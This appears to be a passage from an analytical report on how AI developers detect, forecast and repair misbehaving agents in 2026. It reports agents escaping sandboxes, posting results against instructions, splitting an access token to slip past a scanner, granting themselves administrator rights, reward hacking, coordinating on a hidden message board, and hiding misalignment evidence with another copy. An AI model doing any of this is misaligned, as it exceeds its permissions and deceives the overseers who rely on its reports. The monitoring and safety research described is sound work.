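The institute also defines warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control that nobody can correct). Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

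The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed a real company and showed several indicators at once, which suggests level 4. A scale that sorts events partly by where they begin will understate the severity of a test that escapes its controlled environment.

The institute says that all seven indicators had already appeared somewhere, in experiments, research or real use. So their mere presence can't provide much further warning. How much a sign should change a forecast depends on how much more common it is when disaster is coming:

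$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{disaster coming})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no disaster coming})}$$

Suppose the starting chance of disaster is 5%. Seeing a sign that appears in 95% of the worlds heading for disaster and 80% of the others raises that chance only to 5.9%. Seeing a sign that appears in 60% of the worlds heading for disaster and 10% of the others raises it to 24%. Forecasters would therefore learn more from signs that are still rare, such as an agent that keeps deceiving people for weeks.

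### What a forecaster could have known in June 2026

On 26 June 2026, 15 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, but gave no percentage. In one task, Sol hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

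Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. Its estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR also had information about incidents inside OpenAI, including at least one in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out the same day and, as R&D World reported, acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

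A careful reader could have concluded that Sol would cheat on the next hard test too, and would look for weaknesses in the software running it. That was a good reason to check the security of the test environment before a hacking test, where the model has to attack software anyway. The reader might also have guessed that copies of the model would help one another hide the cheating.

Readers of the published reports could not have foreseen that some tasks in the coming test were impossible, that its isolation would fail, or that the agents would target Hugging Face. In addition, METR's report was about Sol, whereas OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to an internal research model. OpenAI's staff could have made a better forecast, because they had seen agents use an improvised message board in May.

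Suppose a forecaster had started with a 2% chance that an OpenAI agent would break into an outside company within a month, and judged METR's findings five times as likely if such a break-in was coming as if it was not. The forecaster's estimate would have risen to about 9%. That would have justified a few days of checking the test environment, though a break-in would still have been unlikely. A break-in did happen, but that doesn't show that 9% was too low.

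METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this much, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. The events of July only partly supported this reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring led staff to the evidence, but only a week after the attack had ended. METR had good evidence that OpenAI would detect misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in time to stop it.

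The forecaster would also have wrongly assumed that no break-in had happened yet. By 26 June, Claude models had already broken into real organisations in at least two tests, one in January and one in April, but Anthropic did not find out until after the Hugging Face break-in.

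## Whether countermeasures work on the next model and arrive in time

A detector or a forecast can show that a model is dangerous, but developers still have to make it safer. The last two of the six steps require countermeasures that work on more capable models and are in use before those models can defeat oversight.

### From a diagnosed failure to a repair

A repair has four stages.

1. The developer reproduces the failure under controlled conditions and measures how often it happens.
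2. It looks for the cause, which may lie in what training rewarded, in the environment (an impossible task, for example), or in both.
3. It changes the cause.
4. It runs the original situation again, together with new situations that played no part in the repair, to check that the behaviour has gone and that the model hasn't just learned to hide it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a repair that followed most of this route. The company had built a model to work alone for long periods, and a few staff were using it internally. During one exercise, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The exercise's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner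 detected an access token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token.

OpenAI suspended access and turned these failures into tests. It found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and that training it to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself. When it replayed a small number of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

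That result is weaker than it sounds. If the monitor was still catching misbehaviour, training had not removed the cause. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its staff linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The company had not extended its reasoning monitors to the tests in which the break-in began, so they gave no protection there.

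### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

Closing particular holes in early July had not stopped the agents for long, so investigators later looked at why they kept trying.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the model's training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden original, copied it exactly, and received a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, using a website that offered no way to do so. It gave itself administrator rights over its machine and used them to change the time. Training rewarded this kind of conduct too, which made the model more likely to repeat it.

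Probing of this sort and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of teaching agents to work together through an approved tool. The timing is consistent with the rewards having caused the attack, but doesn't prove it. Training the same model again without those rewards, to see whether it still broke out, would be a stronger test but an expensive one.

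The environment also contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

OpenAI could respond at several depths.

| Response | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
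| Block the route the agents used | One hole | The tendency to look for another |
| Add the instructions and software that customers' versions have | The model's situation | The model itself |
| Remove impossible tasks from the test | One trigger | Impossible tasks in ordinary work |
| Reward agents for how they do a task | The training | Any cheating the grader misses |

OpenAI found that adding the customers' instructions and software could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the same hacking test. This is easy and worth doing, but the tendency returns whenever somebody runs the model without those additions. A hundredfold cut also might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a rough estimate, it would reduce the 700 or so agents that joined the attack to seven, and those seven could still have shared what they found.

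Changing the behaviour that training rewards comes closest to fixing the cause. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training exercises also teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials.

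The weakness of this approach is that a grader rewards any cheating it fails to detect. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it had not yet observed most of those that shaped the July model. To show that new graders have removed the behaviour, OpenAI would need tests that neither the graders nor the model had encountered during training.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

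Repairs take researchers' time, and AI may be able to do some of the work. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

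Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A method that raises a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. A method that closes 80%, 70% and none of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

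The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures, on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. When another AI held conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. However, the agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In two of the study's comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

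For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct contest, but take the result to show that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match.

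The cost supports that reading. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the chips for training, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The repaired model scored 65% on a test covering the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The unfinished version had already had some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

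None of this shows that agents could repair a failure nobody has found. They need a benchmark to work on, and before May 2026 nobody had one for agents that build a secret message board. Even after an outbreak, one benchmark would not be enough, because the methods agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalise. Researchers would have to turn one incident into several quite different tests before giving them to the agents. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool to do that from a few transcripts.

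The study also did not test whether the repairs still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because the July agents picked up their habits during reinforcement learning. Some failures appear only over days of work, so testing a repair for them takes far longer than half an hour.

A monitor and a second review confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts.

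### The timing condition

Even a repair that works is useless if it comes too late. If $L$ is the lead time, early outbreaks lead to defences in time only if

$$L > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{accept}} + t_{\text{fund}} + t_{\text{research}} + t_{\text{deploy}}$$

Suppose these delays are 3, 1, 3, 12 and 3 months, for a total of 22 months. The first three resemble what happened in 2026. Anthropic took about three months to find its April break-in, OpenAI called its own break-in a warning shot five weeks after disclosing it, and Britain announced its extra money three months after that disclosure. The last two are guesses. Adding up all five assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends, but a company repairing its own model can start work before anyone else has accepted or funded anything.

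Models keep improving in the meantime. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, then after a delay of $d$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{d/4}$$

| Delay | Example | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic finding its April break-in | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | The research stage above | 8 times |
| 22 months | All five stages above | 45 times |
| 31 months | Microsoft's 2002 memo to its 2004 release | 215 times |

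If a defence took as long as Microsoft's, AI systems would be 215 times as capable, by this measure, when it was ready as the ones that prompted it. This assumes that capability doubles steadily every four months. If it doubled every eight months, they would be about 15 times as capable.

### What the growth figures measure

The measure people usually have in mind is the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. Evaluators estimate it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results.

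A model with a ten-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, and it may finish them in minutes. This doesn't mean that it can run unattended for ten hours. The tasks also mostly have clear answers, whereas real jobs often don't. More importantly for oversight, the horizon doesn't measure how well a model hides its actions or defeats a monitor, so an eightfold rise could come with a small improvement in those skills or a very large one.

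Recent values are unreliable because the best models now complete most of the tasks that evaluators have. Too few harder tasks remain to show where the success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends heavily on how evaluators extend the curve. It also depends on how they treat cheating. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted cheating as failure or as success, differ about 25-fold, equivalent to about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

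AI progress may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

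Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

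The uncertainty makes a large difference to the timing. If the doubling time was four months before the speed-up, a 12-month delay would mean 10-fold growth at the bottom of METR's range, 52-fold at the central estimate, and more than 400-fold at the top. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

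EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of something close to the lead time, which nobody can measure directly. In the model, AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. Some of this work makes the next systems easier to oversee and some makes them harder to oversee, and developers try to detect and correct the harmful part. In the typical failing case, a fifth of the AI work is harmful about 17 months after AI begins contributing as much to development as people do. In the fastest cases, this takes five months. A 22-month response would be too late in both, unless the first outbreak came well before AI's contribution matched people's.

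The model assumes that all misbehaviour spreads from one generation of AI to the next, which EleutherAI says is not true today. This assumption overstates the chance of failure, although other simplifications understate it. In the model's central case, detection and repair would have to be three to six times as effective as assumed to keep the harmful share just under 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily uses as the threshold for high risk.

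### Preparing before an outbreak

The delays in accepting and funding are the easiest to shorten in advance. Governments can set aside money to be released after an agreed kind of incident, and companies can decide beforehand who may stop a training run. OpenAI made such a rule in August. When its monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, on-call staff traced an alert about unusual network activity to agents using a message board, and let the test continue.

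In the example above, preparation that cut acceptance and funding from four months to one would reduce the total from 22 months to 19. It would do little to shorten the year of research, which is the largest part of the delay.

Plans also tend to fit the last emergency. South Korea's new procedures, for example, covered tests but not vaccines. A written plan may not help if nobody recognises the event it covers. OpenAI describes the incident response plan it is now strengthening as an existing one, but the people in charge in July still missed the significance of the message board. Still, preparation takes few resources compared with the alternatives, and a plan that people practise is more likely to work in an unfamiliar event than one they only keep on file.

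### Using AI to speed up the research

Automated researchers could shorten the longest delay, but they also speed up capability research, which shortens the lead time. Suppose that without them the lead time is 24 months and the response takes 22, including 12 months of research, so it arrives just in time. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the lead time falls to 12 months but the response still takes 16, because the other ten months of delay are unchanged. The response now comes four months late. To gain from AI, defenders have to use it more than capability researchers do, or use it to shorten the other delays too.

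Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers get feedback more easily. Safety researchers may need many long runs to observe harder failures reliably.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could mislead developers even if the automated researchers are honest and find methods that look good. The research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. People and agents could miss the same systematic errors, and a developer could then release a dangerous model, confident that it was safe.

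This objection has less force against the August study, which used fixed benchmarks to judge whether a method worked. It suggests using automated researchers mainly on failures that people can already measure. Outbreaks would then be more useful than before, because each one that people turn into a set of tests gives the automated researchers a new problem to work on.

### The pauses of 2026

Slowing development lengthens the lead time directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried it in 2026.

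| Developer | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Ended in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date announced in August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | On hold as of 26 August |
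| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Repairs to security, monitoring and shutdown systems | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Still in force in early December |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the first two pauses, which followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed them one at a time. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. When a pause is run this way, defensive research restarts before some capability research does.

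OpenAI's 11-day September pause in frontier model training began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. It fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents could not "trivially exploit" any remaining route while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may remain.

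Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were sufficient. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several flaws in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

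Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

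Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Its safety researchers get a short head start if they can use the new model during that time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

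### How much slowing down would help

These pauses are short compared with the delays they have to make up for. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks and about 1.07 in 11 days. A six-week pause would extend a 12-month lead time to 13.5 months, far short of the 22 months needed in the example. If every leading developer worked at half speed for the whole period, the lead time would be 24 months, which would be just enough.

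The usual objection to pausing is that others will not slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company pauses alone for longer than its lead, a competitor's models will therefore set the deadline for countermeasures.

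When Amodei first called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. OpenAI's leaders responded to his November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

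Amodei now wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Under such a law, a slow defence would delay the next model, so defences would mostly arrive in time in the countries that enforced it. The law would be weakest at the fourth stage of a repair, where the regulator would have to distinguish a model that had stopped misbehaving from one that had learned to hide it. In 2026, developers could not reliably do that themselves.
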